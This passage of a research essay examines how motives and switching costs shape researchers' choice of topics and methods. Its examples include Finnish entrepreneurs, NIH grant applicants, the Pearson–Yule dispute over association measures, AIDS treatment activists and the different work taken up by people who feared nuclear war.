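We can't tell from correlations like these whether experience causes people to choose different work. Einiö and colleagues therefore looked for a nearly random source of experience. They followed 51,186 people who studied in Finland and later became entrepreneurs, and compared students who took the same programme at the same school in different years. The share of women in each intake varies partly by chance, so men who had many female classmates should otherwise resemble men who had few. The researchers found no sign in the students' family backgrounds that certain kinds of future entrepreneurs had ended up in particular intakes.

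Men who had studied with more women later ran businesses in industries that sold slightly more to women. An increase of 34 percentage points in the share of female classmates raised the share of sales to women by 0.64 points. By the same estimate, going from no female classmates to all female classmates would raise it by just 1.9 points, from an average of about 64%. The measure doesn't capture changes in what a business sells within its industry, so the full effect may be larger. There was no clear effect on women, or on men and women combined.

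The pattern was similar for family income. Entrepreneurs from better-off families who had studied with poorer classmates tended to choose industries that sell more to poorer households. Neither kind of exposure raised the entrepreneurs' own incomes, so it is unlikely that classmates had simply pointed them to more profitable markets.

In the companion paper *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) estimate that differences in college classmates explain about a quarter of inventors' tendency to serve consumers of their own gender. This estimate comes from a model of the whole economy and depends more on modelling assumptions than the comparison between intakes does.

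The men in Finland had no new personal need for products aimed at women. They may have learned what women wanted or come to care more about it, and the data can't separate the two. Their experience changed their work without giving them anything to gain, so part of the 35% gap in medical patents may also have little to do with self-interest.

### What it costs to change topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, lets scientists propose almost any project related to health. It also issues targeted calls for proposals, which set money aside for particular topics. A scientist who answers a call far from their earlier work has decided that the money is worth changing topics for.

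Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these decisions to put a price on changing direction. In simplified form, the model is:

chance of applying = a × similarity + b × money on offer − c × expected rivals + other influences

Similarity measures how closely the wording of a call matches the scientist's earlier publications. The ratio of a to b shows how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

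Larger sums attract more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so ignoring competition would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are. To correct for this, Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money alone, then added up the predictions for everyone else to estimate how many rivals that scientist would expect. The second estimate included this number. In one version of the calculation, similarity had nearly seven times as much influence as money before the correction and about four times as much after it.

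The main result is that a change of one standard deviation in similarity is worth as much to a scientist as a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding. The 2018 working paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change in direction "qualitatively small". In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a close next project. Work on a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about one standard deviation further away, though it would still be vaccine research in monkeys.

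Myers (2024), in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, gives the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10% increase in expected funding changes a scientist's direction by about 1%. Most scientists ignore funding calls that are far from their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

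The price of getting scientists to change topics reflects several things. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, new subjects take time to learn, and some scientists like what they already do. Scientists who love their topic and scientists who can't afford to leave it would look the same in these data. The NIH also uses targeted calls partly to fill gaps in neglected areas. If scientists dislike those areas for other reasons, some of the measured price may reflect that dislike rather than the distance from their earlier work.

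Accounts differ on how long the change lasts. The American Council on Science and Health summarised the working paper as finding that many researchers went back to their main interests when the award ended, typically after four years. In the 2024 slides, Myers answers "yes" to whether the changes persist. On this evidence, a funder can't assume either that one grant will move a scientist permanently or that the change will end after a fixed period.

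Changing topics may also hurt scientists' reputations. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that papers tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work. This penalty appears across fields, career stages and types of funding, and it also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19. Scientists who care strongly about their careers therefore have good reason to stay with their current topic, even when another problem seems more important.

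High switching costs benefit society when they keep scientists working on an unfashionable subject that later becomes urgent. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers describes in the slides, scientists otherwise put too little effort into technologies that nobody will pay for yet, because a rival may overtake their work before there is demand for it.

### How much pay scientists give up

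Job offers provide another way to measure what scientists value. Myers sets out a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern, who compared offers to the same scientist from different employers. Some of the jobs allowed more scientific work than others. In a simplified version of Stern's model, the wage in a job that allows science is:

wage = ability × (1 + scientist's share of the firm's gains from science − taste for science)

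Suppose a scientist could earn $100,000 in a job that involves no science. If their share of the gains is 0.1 and their taste for science is 0.3, the scientific job pays $80,000. The scientist accepts $20,000 less because the work itself is worth $30,000 to them.

Stern compared several job offers made to the same person and found that jobs that were more scientific paid less. Comparing different scientists would hide this, since the most able people tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern's method works only if all the offers were serious and if people with several offers resemble those with one.

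Surveys measure motives more directly. In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen found that scientists and engineers in American companies tended to produce more patents if they cared more about intellectual challenge or about money, and fewer if they cared more about job security. Alice Lam (2011) sorted British academics' reasons for commercial work into "gold" (money), "ribbon" (recognition) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of solving problems), and found that money mattered less to most of them than the other two.

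All of these count as career motives in the sense used here. A funder that assumes career motives are only about money will probably overestimate what a larger grant can do. The two surveys cover how much people produced and why they took up commercial work, but they don't show that people with different motives chose different research problems.

### Accidents and colleagues

Projects often change direction even when nobody pays for it. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers about what happened between winning a grant and publishing the results. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents, and several said failed experiments had led to new ideas. Other changes came from outside, as when some institutions moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19 at short notice. A shortage of laboratory materials could make a change impossible.

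The interviewees also said that flexible funders made it easier to follow unexpected results. One compared some funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn recommends longer-term support, so that worries about job security do not override the wish to meet a social need. The 21 interviews can show how projects change but not how common each cause is. People who look back on a successful project may also remember more luck than planning.

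Money for one topic can produce results in another. Myers cites a study of NIH funding by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, in which half of the patents from additional spending were for diseases other than the intended one. A researcher's motive for starting a project is a similarly weak predictor of what the project will produce.

Colleagues affect topics as well. *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection* (Danús, Davis and colleagues, 2024) examines just over 120 job offers that three American chemical engineering departments made to young researchers between 2007 and 2017. Those who accepted and those who declined started out about equally close to the department's topics. Afterwards, 60% of those who accepted moved closer, compared with 32% of those who declined. The comparison leaves out papers written with the new colleagues, so joint projects do not explain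 the difference. Some of those who accepted may have been planning to move in that direction anyway, which would make the departments seem more influential than they were.

The same study tested whether men and women respond differently, using data on 6,221 academics in five fields. In every field except physics, newly hired women moved less towards their department's topics if the share of women among its established staff was above the median. Men showed no such difference. Danús and colleagues do not know the cause, but their results suggest that the effect of gender on topic choice depends on where a person works.

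### What carries over to safety fields

A woman who develops a treatment for menopause may want it for herself, want to help other women, or know about symptoms her male colleagues have overlooked. Koning, Samila and Ferguson emphasise exposure and awareness, which are closer to knowledge than to motive. Differences by social origin are just as ambiguous, as is any gender difference among applicants to AI safety programmes. We therefore can't infer from these studies how strongly the survival motive affects problem choice.

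The effect may be weaker in safety fields because everyone has a stake in avoiding extinction, so no group of researchers has as distinct a stake as the all-female teams did. People who have lived through an epidemic or a flood may also notice problems that others miss, but no researcher has comparable experience of human extinction.

The difficulty of switching topics probably carries over better, though it will vary. A biosecurity researcher with a specialised laboratory is in much the same position as the NIH scientists. Someone who tests AI models needs less physical equipment, but still has skills and a reputation to lose. Newcomers have the least to lose, so motives may have the most influence when people first enter a field, but newcomers also have the least authority over what their team works on. Founders of new organisations are an exception, since they can often choose both the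 problem and the people. The evidence on company founders suggests that their backgrounds matter more than their employees' do.

A better test for safety fields would follow researchers before and after the birth of a first child. A child gives a parent a greater stake in the next 80 years without changing what they know about pathogens or AI models. If new parents shifted their work towards dangers expected later in the century while similar colleagues without children did not, the survival motive would be a plausible cause. The study would also have to record changes in jobs and working hours, because a new parent may need a steadier income and have less time to learn a new subject.

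## Can motives change methods as well as topics?

Two researchers can work on the same topic and still disagree about what to measure, which cases to leave out and how much evidence is enough. The studies of inventors and grant applicants cover only the choice of topic. The best evidence on methods comes from histories of two disputes, one about a statistical formula in early twentieth-century Britain and one about AIDS drug trials in the United States. Nobody recorded motives in advance in either case, so any link between motive and method is a historian's inference.

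### Three ways to measure one association

The British statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule disagreed about how to measure the association between two characteristics. Suppose 200 people catch smallpox, half of them vaccinated.

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 90 | 10 |
| Unvaccinated | 60 | 40 |

Call the four counts a, b, c and d, reading across the rows. Yule's measure, which he proposed in 1900, is:

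Q = (ad − bc) ÷ (ad + bc) = (3,600 − 600) ÷ (3,600 + 600) = 0.71

The phi coefficient is an ordinary correlation in which each characteristic can take only two values:

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √(product of the row and column totals) = 3,000 ÷ √(100 × 100 × 150 × 50) = 0.35

Both are zero when vaccination makes no difference. Q reaches 1 when no vaccinated patient dies, even if some unvaccinated patients recover. Phi reaches 1 only if every vaccinated patient recovers and every unvaccinated patient dies.

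Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient requires an extra assumption. Each patient has some hidden degree of effective vaccination and some hidden strength to resist smallpox, and both follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Doctors see only whether a patient is above or below a cut-off on each. Half of these patients had the vaccine, so the first cut-off is at the average. Three-quarters recovered, so the second is about 0.67 standard deviations below the average. If the hidden quantities were unrelated, 37.5% of patients would be vaccinated survivors. The actual figure is 45%, which implies a correlation of about 0.57 between the hidden quantities. (A common shortcut formula gives 0.61.)

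The measures also behave differently when more people have the vaccine. Suppose there are 1,000 vaccinated patients instead of 100, and nine in ten still recover.

| Measure | 100 vaccinated patients | 1,000 vaccinated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tetrachoric | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Phi | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, considered it a great advantage that Q stays stable when the number of vaccinated people changes, because that number depends on how actively the authorities enforce the vaccination laws, which has nothing to do with how well the vaccine works. He also showed how much the choice of measure can matter in practice. Three simple indices of the association between vaccination and recovery, applied to records from Sheffield, Leicester and two London hospitals, ranked the places in three different orders.

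Yule admired the mathematics of Pearson's coefficient but rejected its use on data like these. He wrote that no unvaccinated person is more unvaccinated than another, and that people who have died of smallpox are "all equally dead". It is also impossible to check from four counts whether the supposed hidden quantities follow a normal curve. But Yule's *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* accepts that some categories, such as sanity and insanity, may shade into each other.

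### Why heredity research wanted a hidden variable

Pearson wanted to compare how strongly people inherit different characteristics. He could measure fathers' and sons' heights in inches and calculate a correlation, which came to about 0.5, but eye colour was recorded only in named shades. He reasoned that shade probably depended on the amount of some pigment, and that this amount probably followed a normal curve. If so, he could estimate the correlation between fathers' and sons' pigment and compare it with the correlation for height. The coefficients Q and phi would not have given him figures on the same scale.

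The eye-colour correlation he published in 1900 was 0.55. In 1903 he extended the comparison to schoolchildren's mental qualities, as rated by their teachers, and argued that people inherit these about as strongly as physical ones. This conclusion was very important to supporters of eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. If ability was largely inherited, they could argue that schools and better living conditions would do little to raise it.

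Yule tested the assumption on Pearson's eye-colour data, which had eight shades that Pearson had divided into light and dark at a single point. If the hidden quantities behaved as Pearson supposed, the coefficient should be about the same wherever one drew the line. Yule tried 16 combinations of dividing points for fathers and sons and got values from 0.27 to 0.58. Pearson's figure was close to the top of that range. Yule estimated the average correlation between parents and children at about one-third, while Pearson's figures averaged about one-half.

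The same problem appeared with characteristics that nobody needed to hide. The correlation between the ages of husbands and wives in the 1901 census was 0.91, but Pearson's method gave values from 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the age at which Yule divided the couples. Pearson had seen similar discrepancies in height data and had admitted that it was hard to find material that fitted his assumption. He still used the coefficient in his next paper as if it were an ordinary correlation.

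Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in 1913 with a paper of more than 150 pages, accusing Yule of treating the names of classes as real things. Neither side persuaded the other, and both kinds of measure survive. Q rescales the odds ratio (ad ÷ bc, or 6 in the smallpox example), which is now standard in epidemiology. Geneticists still use hidden normal variables to study inherited risk of disease. Yarnold (2016), in *Novometric Statistical Analysis and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, offers a method that works whether the analyst treats the categories as ordered or as separate kinds.

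### Did eugenics affect the mathematics?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie thought that motives had shaped statistical methods. His *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925* (1978) suggests that different social interests produced and sustained the controversy between Pearson and Yule. In his account, Pearson's eugenics required a measure of the strength of inheritance that would work for any human characteristic. Yule had no such programme and worked on practical questions such as poverty and vaccination, where a simple summary of the table was enough. In a later book on Pearson and two other leading statisticians, MacKenzie wrote that "eugenics did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". The geneticist A.W.F. Edwards quoted this sentence in *Hereditary Genius*, a 1981 review in the London Review of Books. He thought it an empty observation that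 background and early experience largely determine a person's intellectual motivation. MacKenzie's claim about content goes further and needs separate evidence.

Pearson's motive, at least, is well documented. The teaching slides *Statistics and eugenics* quote a 1912 lecture in which he said that the task of showing that Darwinism applied to human beings "gave for many years the raison d'etre of my statistical work". The lecture was part of a series run by the Eugenics Laboratory, where listeners would have welcomed that reason, but the subjects of his papers also support his account.

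Training is a poor alternative explanation, because Yule had been Pearson's assistant at University College London and learned much of his statistics there. Pearson's view of biology is a better one. He thought that most characteristics of living things vary continuously, which would have given him reason to look for hidden quantities even without an interest in eugenics. He also used the coefficient on questions other than heredity. The James Lind Library's *A statistical note on Karl Pearson's 1904 meta-analysis* describes his use of it on tables about the effects of inoculation. In that work he worried that more careful men might have volunteered for the vaccine, making it look better than it was, and he proposed registering volunteers and inoculating every second one. Pearson may have built the tool for heredity and then kept using it out of habit, or he may have thought it was the right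 tool for any table of this kind.

Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient had the advantage of making eye colour and ability look comparable with height. A wish to make inheritance look strong explains little about why he used it, because Yule's Q is usually larger, as it is in the smallpox example.

Steve Woolgar, another sociologist of science, attacked this style of explanation in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981). He argued that scientists have many possible interests, so a historian who already knows which side a scientist took can always find one that fits. If the historian infers Pearson's interest from his choice of coefficient and then uses that interest to explain the choice, the argument is circular. MacKenzie replied in the same journal that year, accusing Woolgar of holding history to a positivist standard. He defended claims about interests as ordinary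 historical hypotheses, which further evidence can support or undermine.

The reply is fairly convincing for Pearson, because his papers and lectures reveal his aims independently of the dispute with Yule. It is weaker for Yule. Having no eugenic programme is compatible with almost any method, and it is much easier to infer the interest that supposedly led him to Q from his choice of Q itself.

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, suggests a way to make such claims more precise. In his view, an explanation should show why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative, and what would have had to be different for the alternative to happen. Eugenics plausibly explains why Pearson wanted a correlation for unmeasured characteristics instead of just a summary of the table. It is a poor explanation of why he assumed a normal curve instead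 of another shape, since he knew the mathematics of the normal curve best. So the motive probably affected what Pearson required of a method, while his mathematical training determined much of the method's form.

A motive's influence can also outlast the people who had it. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics* argues that traces of the eugenics movement remain in correlation and related measures. But people who use the tetrachoric coefficient today need not share Pearson's aims, and a survey of their motives would not reveal why the method exists.

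### Patients who wanted to live

AIDS activists in the 1980s had a more direct reason to care about method, since many of them expected to die of the disease. In 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, complained that drug companies, officials and doctors all had a say in research. "The persons with AIDS who want their lives must be there, too," he wrote. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) quotes James and examines how activists without scientific training came to influence the design of clinical trials. Epstein's book on the subject, *Impure Science* (1996), draws on scientific papers, press coverage, meetings and 30 interviews, according to a review.

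The activists first demanded access to drugs. From the mid-1980s they ran "buyers clubs", which imported unproven treatments and distributed them to patients, and they pressed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, to approve drugs faster. The FDA approved the first drug, AZT, in early 1987. The conflicts around it changed how the FDA works, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity*. But activists soon realised that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, and by the late 1980s they had turned to the NIH's publicly funded trials.

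The activists had to learn how trials worked before they could argue about them. Mark Harrington, a leader of the New York group ACT UP who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every scientific and bureaucratic word he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for inaccuracies like those in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but that Harrington later became a sophisticated contributor.

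In the dispute over trial eligibility, patients' wish to survive became an argument about method. Researchers wanted uniform groups of patients, so that differences in outcome would be due to the drug, and they often excluded people who had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, who had AIDS, wanted to join a trial of a drug that might stop him from going blind, but could not because he had already tried a different treatment. His roommate was delaying treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said in 1989, shortly before his death.

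This was partly a moral complaint, but activists also argued that the rules were bad for science. Strict rules could make it hard to recruit patients. Some patients lied to get in, and others secretly took additional drugs once accepted. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40% to 20%. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly obtain it, deaths in that group fall to 35%, and the drug appears to save 15 patients in 100 instead of 20. Activists also argued, with support from some biostatisticians, that a trial made up mostly of middle-class white men could not show how a drug would work in everyone else who needed it.

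This criticism already existed within medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a specialist in clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the varied patients whom doctors actually treat. James found the distinction in a book by another Yale professor and explained it to his readers in 1988. The survival motive gave activists a reason to take the pragmatic side of the dispute, and allies in medicine and statistics helped them win. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. Activists became voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

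Access outside trials widened too. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed AIDS research at the NIH, backed a "parallel track", which let people who could not join a trial take a promising drug while the trial continued. Some researchers feared that patients would have less reason to enrol, but supporters replied that people who joined by choice would be more likely to follow the trial's rules.

This influence depended on more than the wish to survive. Injecting drug users and people with haemophilia were also dying of AIDS, but most of the leading treatment activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men. Gay communities already had political organisations, money and many members with professional training. Epstein also emphasises that researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow instructions, which gave activists bargaining power.

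### Second thoughts about early approval

Activists also wanted trials to finish sooner. A trial that counts deaths may take years, so researchers can use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that they think will predict how patients fare. For HIV, the obvious candidate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In 1991 the FDA approved a second HIV drug, ddI, largely because it improved CD4 counts.

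A surrogate helps patients only if it predicts what they care about. In 1993 researchers announced the first results of Concorde, a European trial in 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Half took AZT immediately and half waited until they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but about 18% of each group developed AIDS or died within three years. Judging early treatment by CD4 counts alone would have overstated its benefit.

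By then some activists had begun to change their minds about strict trials. As hopes of a quick cure faded and the benefits of existing drugs came into dispute, several leading figures, particularly on the East Coast, wanted "hard data". In 1994 Harrington's new organisation, the Treatment Action Group, urged the FDA not to give early approval to the drug saquinavir without a large trial to show whether it kept people alive and healthy. Other activists were furious. Both groups had reasonable fears. Early approval could leave patients taking a useless drug for years, but if the drug worked, people could die during a delay. The FDA approved saquinavir early, in 1995, and combinations including drugs of its class soon cut AIDS deaths sharply.

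Activists on both sides of this argument wanted people with HIV to survive, so that motive alone cannot explain which methods they preferred. Their beliefs about the drugs mattered, and time probably did too, because someone likely to die within a year has little use for trial results that are three years away. Experience inside the research system may also have changed some activists. Critics accused those who sat on committees of losing touch with the patients they represented. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted these activists in any fundamental way, but did find that the activists had come to trust controlled experiments more.

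### Where motives have room to influence methods

Motives can influence the choice of method most when several methods are defensible because they answer different questions. Phi describes the link between being vaccinated and surviving, while the tetrachoric coefficient estimates a link between unobserved quantities. A fastidious trial tests whether a drug works under controlled conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests whether it helps patients in ordinary medical practice. Which question is more important cannot be settled with data, so people reasonably choose based on what they want to know and how soon they need the answer.

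Once people have chosen a question, evidence leaves them less freedom. Pearson's aims gave him a reason to want a single scale for all inherited characteristics, but the eye-colour data still did not fit a normal curve. Patients who wanted to live had reason to hope that a higher CD4 count meant a longer life, but also reason to pay attention when the Concorde trial suggested that it might not.

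## Why did people who feared the same nuclear war work on different problems?

Americans who worried about nuclear war after 1945 faced much the same danger but worked on very different problems. Some drafted plans for international control. Others collected children's teeth to measure fallout, planned shelters, studied how to keep deterrence stable, developed ways to detect underground tests or designed warheads. This variety suggests that the wish to survive was not enough to determine what they worked on.

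| Group | Stated motive | Problem | Method | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Duty to warn; fear for American cities | International control of the bomb | Technical and political argument | The Army, until they left the bomb project |
| St Louis tooth survey | Parents' fear for children; scientists' wish to inform the public | How much fallout children absorb | Measuring strontium-90 in baby teeth | US Public Health Service; a leukaemia charity |
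| Boston physicians | Fear of a coming war; duty as doctors | What a bomb would do to a city | Casualty estimates from published data | Apparently nobody |
| Eugene Wigner | Protecting civilians | Shelters | Technical and social research | The federal government |
| Strategists | Preventing war while both sides stay armed | Stable deterrence | Abstract models | Largely the Air Force, universities and foundations |
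| Seismologists | Scientific curiosity, and for some arms control | Telling bomb tests from earthquakes | Networks of seismographs | The Defense Department |
| Livermore designers | Preventing war; a good job | New warheads | Design work and test explosions | The federal weapons budget |

Most of these motives come from what people wrote or told interviewers, sometimes decades later.

### From building the bomb to controlling it

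Fear first led the atomic scientists to build the bomb. In June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory, including the physicist Leo Szilard, sent the government a secret report on what should happen next. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that American scientists had started the work because they feared that Germany would get the weapon and use it without scruple. Germany had now surrendered, and they feared an attack on American cities instead, a "Pearl Harbor disaster, repeated in thousandfold magnification". They still wanted to protect their country, but that now meant preventing an arms race.

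They reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy would preserve the American lead for only a few years, because British, French and Russian scientists already knew the basic physics. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium, since Russia probably had its own. A bigger arsenal might even provoke an attack, because a rival who expected to fall behind would be tempted to strike first. They saw no prospect of a technical defence, so they proposed an international agreement, perhaps enforced by rationing uranium ore. They also urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, because using it on Japan without warning might destroy the trust that an agreement would need.

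The report also included a fallback in case negotiations failed, which was to scatter American factories and people. Franck and colleagues estimated that an enemy with 10 tons of atomic explosives could destroy at least 500 square miles. In 1945, that was enough to cripple the country by hitting a hundred industrial districts of five square miles each. If Americans spread them widely enough, no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The scientists recognised how hard this would be, but wanted experts to start studying it immediately.

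The project's authorities were angry enough to ink out some of the sentences, so it is hard to argue that the scientists were giving their funder what it wanted.

After the war many of the same people formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Its first book, *One World or None* (1946), sold 100,000 copies. According to the Federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), the founders were convinced that there was no secret to protect and no possible defence. In the book, Szilard proposed that an international body of scientists should monitor armaments, and Einstein suggested a supranational army. Inkstick describes world government as the main conviction of the scientists, journalists and politicians involved with the book.

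Physics supported their premises, but physicists had no special knowledge of whether governments would accept inspection, which was a political question. Ivan Oelrich, who wrote the Federation's 2007 introduction, noted that none of the contributors foresaw a world divided between two superpowers. They also expected deterrence to be much weaker than it seems to have been. Someone who had expected deterrence to work would have had less reason to think that only world government could prevent a war.

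### Wigner and the case for shelters

The physicist Eugene Wigner also contributed to *One World or None*, explaining how the bomb works. He and Szilard both came from Budapest and had worked in Berlin. They went together to see Einstein about the danger from Germany in 1939, and both then worked at the Chicago laboratory. Yet in the early 1960s Szilard was still pressing for agreements with the Soviet Union, while Wigner had turned to civil defence. In 1963 Wigner led the Harbor study, in which about 60 scientists and engineers spent six weeks on the subject. He then directed civil defence research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1964 to 1965, according to Nuclear Princeton's *Eugene Wigner (1902-1995)*.

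Wigner hoped that protecting civilians would reduce an enemy's temptation to attack. Franck and colleagues had made the same argument in 1945 for dispersing cities. By the 1960s, talks on international control had failed and both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, so a person could fully accept their reasoning and end up working on protecting civilians as the fallback.

Supporters of shelters and supporters of treaties disagreed about how shelters would affect the chance of war. Suppose that chance is 10% and a war would kill 100 million Americans, so the expected death toll is 10 million. A treaty that halves the chance of war lowers the expected toll by 5 million, and so do shelters that halve the deaths in a war. But if the shelters also make the government bolder and double the chance of war to 20%, the expected toll returns to 10 million. If they instead discourage an attack, as Wigner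 hoped, they save more than 5 million. Two people who are equally afraid of dying can therefore reach opposite conclusions about shelters.

In the essay reprinted as TACDA's *Roadblocks to Civil Defense*, Wigner suggested that some opponents of civil defense wanted the United States to become a second- or third-rate power. But he thought such people were few and had little influence, and he accepted that the opposition could make valid arguments.

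### Teeth in St Louis

The people behind the St Louis Baby Tooth Survey were concerned with fallout that was already reaching children. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere released strontium-90, which is radioactive and behaves like calcium in the body. Rain brought it down onto pasture, cows passed it into their milk, and children stored it in their bones and teeth. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring it in baby teeth. The crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, so a tooth lost at age seven preserves a record of the strontium-90 absorbed around the time of birth.

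A local group, the Committee for Nuclear Information, took up the idea that December. Missouri Encyclopedia counts 185 founding members, including 36 doctors and 93 women. The committee's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, gives the survey's purpose as filling a gap in knowledge and providing the public with accurate information. The children mostly wanted the badge, but parents could be more anxious. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) quotes one who asked for any results on strontium-90 "in our children and what it is doing".

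It is unclear how much the survey arose from fear for local children. A federal study of milk in five cities found the highest level of strontium-90 in St Louis. Missouri Encyclopedia describes the committee as a response to alarm about the city's exposure, while The Appendix treats the survey's location as a coincidence, though the high readings may have encouraged parents to take part. Kalckar, who supplied the method, had begun his article by declining to give an opinion on weapons tests. The parents' fear more clearly affected the scale of the work. Volunteers brought in 10,000 teeth in a single month of 1960, a number that a professional research team would have struggled to collect.

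Louise Reiss, the physician in charge, published the first results in 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* reports on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bone took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could test teeth instead of bone, which they could get only from autopsies. Children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their incisors than children born in 1951.

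Harold Rosenthal, who ran later analyses at Washington University's dental school, found a simple relationship:

strontium-90 in the tooth = K × strontium-90 in milk

Both amounts are per gram of calcium. Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* gives K as 0.63 for a baby incisor and 0.77 for a second baby molar. The incisor's value is lower because about a third of its crown forms before birth, when the mother's body keeps out much of the strontium, while nearly all of the molar's crown forms afterwards. Average levels in incisors rose from almost nothing before 1950 to a peak of 10.6 picocuries per gram of calcium in late 1963 and early 1964. Levels in St Louis were not exceptional, since for children born in 1957, teeth from East Texas and New Orleans contained about a quarter more strontium-90 than teeth from St Louis, and Californian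 teeth contained about half as much.

These figures measured exposure and could not show whether it made children ill. The Public Health Service assumed that there was a safe level and that the milk was well below it. Many scientists thought that every dose added some risk, which is now the standard view. Even so, the Public Health Service paid for the laboratory with a grant of $197,454, and the research helped to undermine the agency's reassurance to the public.

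The survey's political effect is harder to measure than strontium-90 levels. The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, and reports that Reiss's son remembered Kennedy telephoning her. Missouri Encyclopedia says only that news of a thirty-fold increase in strontium-90 since 1951 preceded the treaty's swift passage. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given the US and Soviet governments a reason to negotiate.

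Researchers later recruited 5,361 of the original tooth donors to study cancer near a local waste site, a use of the teeth that the parents had not had in mind (*Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, 2025).

### What doctors could calculate

Bernard Lown, a cardiologist in Boston, was studying sudden cardiac death when a friend took him to hear the peace campaigner Philip Noel-Baker. "I realized that sudden nuclear death was even more important," he recalled in an interview in *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018). In 1961 he gathered a group of young doctors who became Physicians for Social Responsibility. In an account for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lown wrote that they asked what they could do as physicians and decided to estimate the medical consequences of an attack on their own city.

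The *New England Journal of Medicine* published their papers in May 1962. They simplified a congressional committee's scenario to a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on a nearby air base. Using data from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the wartime firestorm in Hamburg, they estimated that even deep blast shelters would collapse within four miles of the explosion. Fires would use up the oxygen in many shelters up to 15 miles away. Of the 3.3 to 3.7 million people in the area, about two million would die immediately and another million would need treatment, but most of the hospitals and doctors would be gone. The papers concluded that physicians had to explore "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

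Fear of war led Lown to leave his old subject for this one. His medical training, rather than that fear, explains why he counted hospital beds when others counted missiles.

The conclusion about shelters also depends on the scenario. The doctors assumed that a 20-megaton bomb, a thousand times as powerful as the 20,000-ton bomb Franck and colleagues had considered, was dropped on a city. Their calculation does not show how much a shelter would help a family 60 miles away, whose main danger would be fallout, so Wigner could have accepted every figure and still wanted to build shelters. The duties of a physician do not lead to a single answer either, since some doctors did want shelters. *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* (2015), published by the rival group Physicians for Civil Defense, attacked Lown's organisation for repeating its old message.

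### Strategists and weapons designers

Strategists assumed that both superpowers would keep their weapons and tried to make sure that neither would use them. Deterrence is stable if neither side can gain by striking first. Suppose each side keeps 100 bombers at 10 airfields. Twenty missiles, two for each airfield, might destroy an entire enemy force, so in a crisis both governments would be under pressure to fire first. If each side has 100 missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, both can wait.

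This approach led to strange recommendations. Each side should want the other's weapons to be safe from attack. Both should also be wary of protecting their cities, because a government that expected its people to survive might be more willing to risk war, so Wigner's shelters, which were meant to save lives, could look like a threat to peace. In 1945, Franck and colleagues had noticed the same temptation to strike first. They saw it as a reason an arms race could never be safe, while the strategists believed that careful choices of weapons and limited agreements could remove the temptation.

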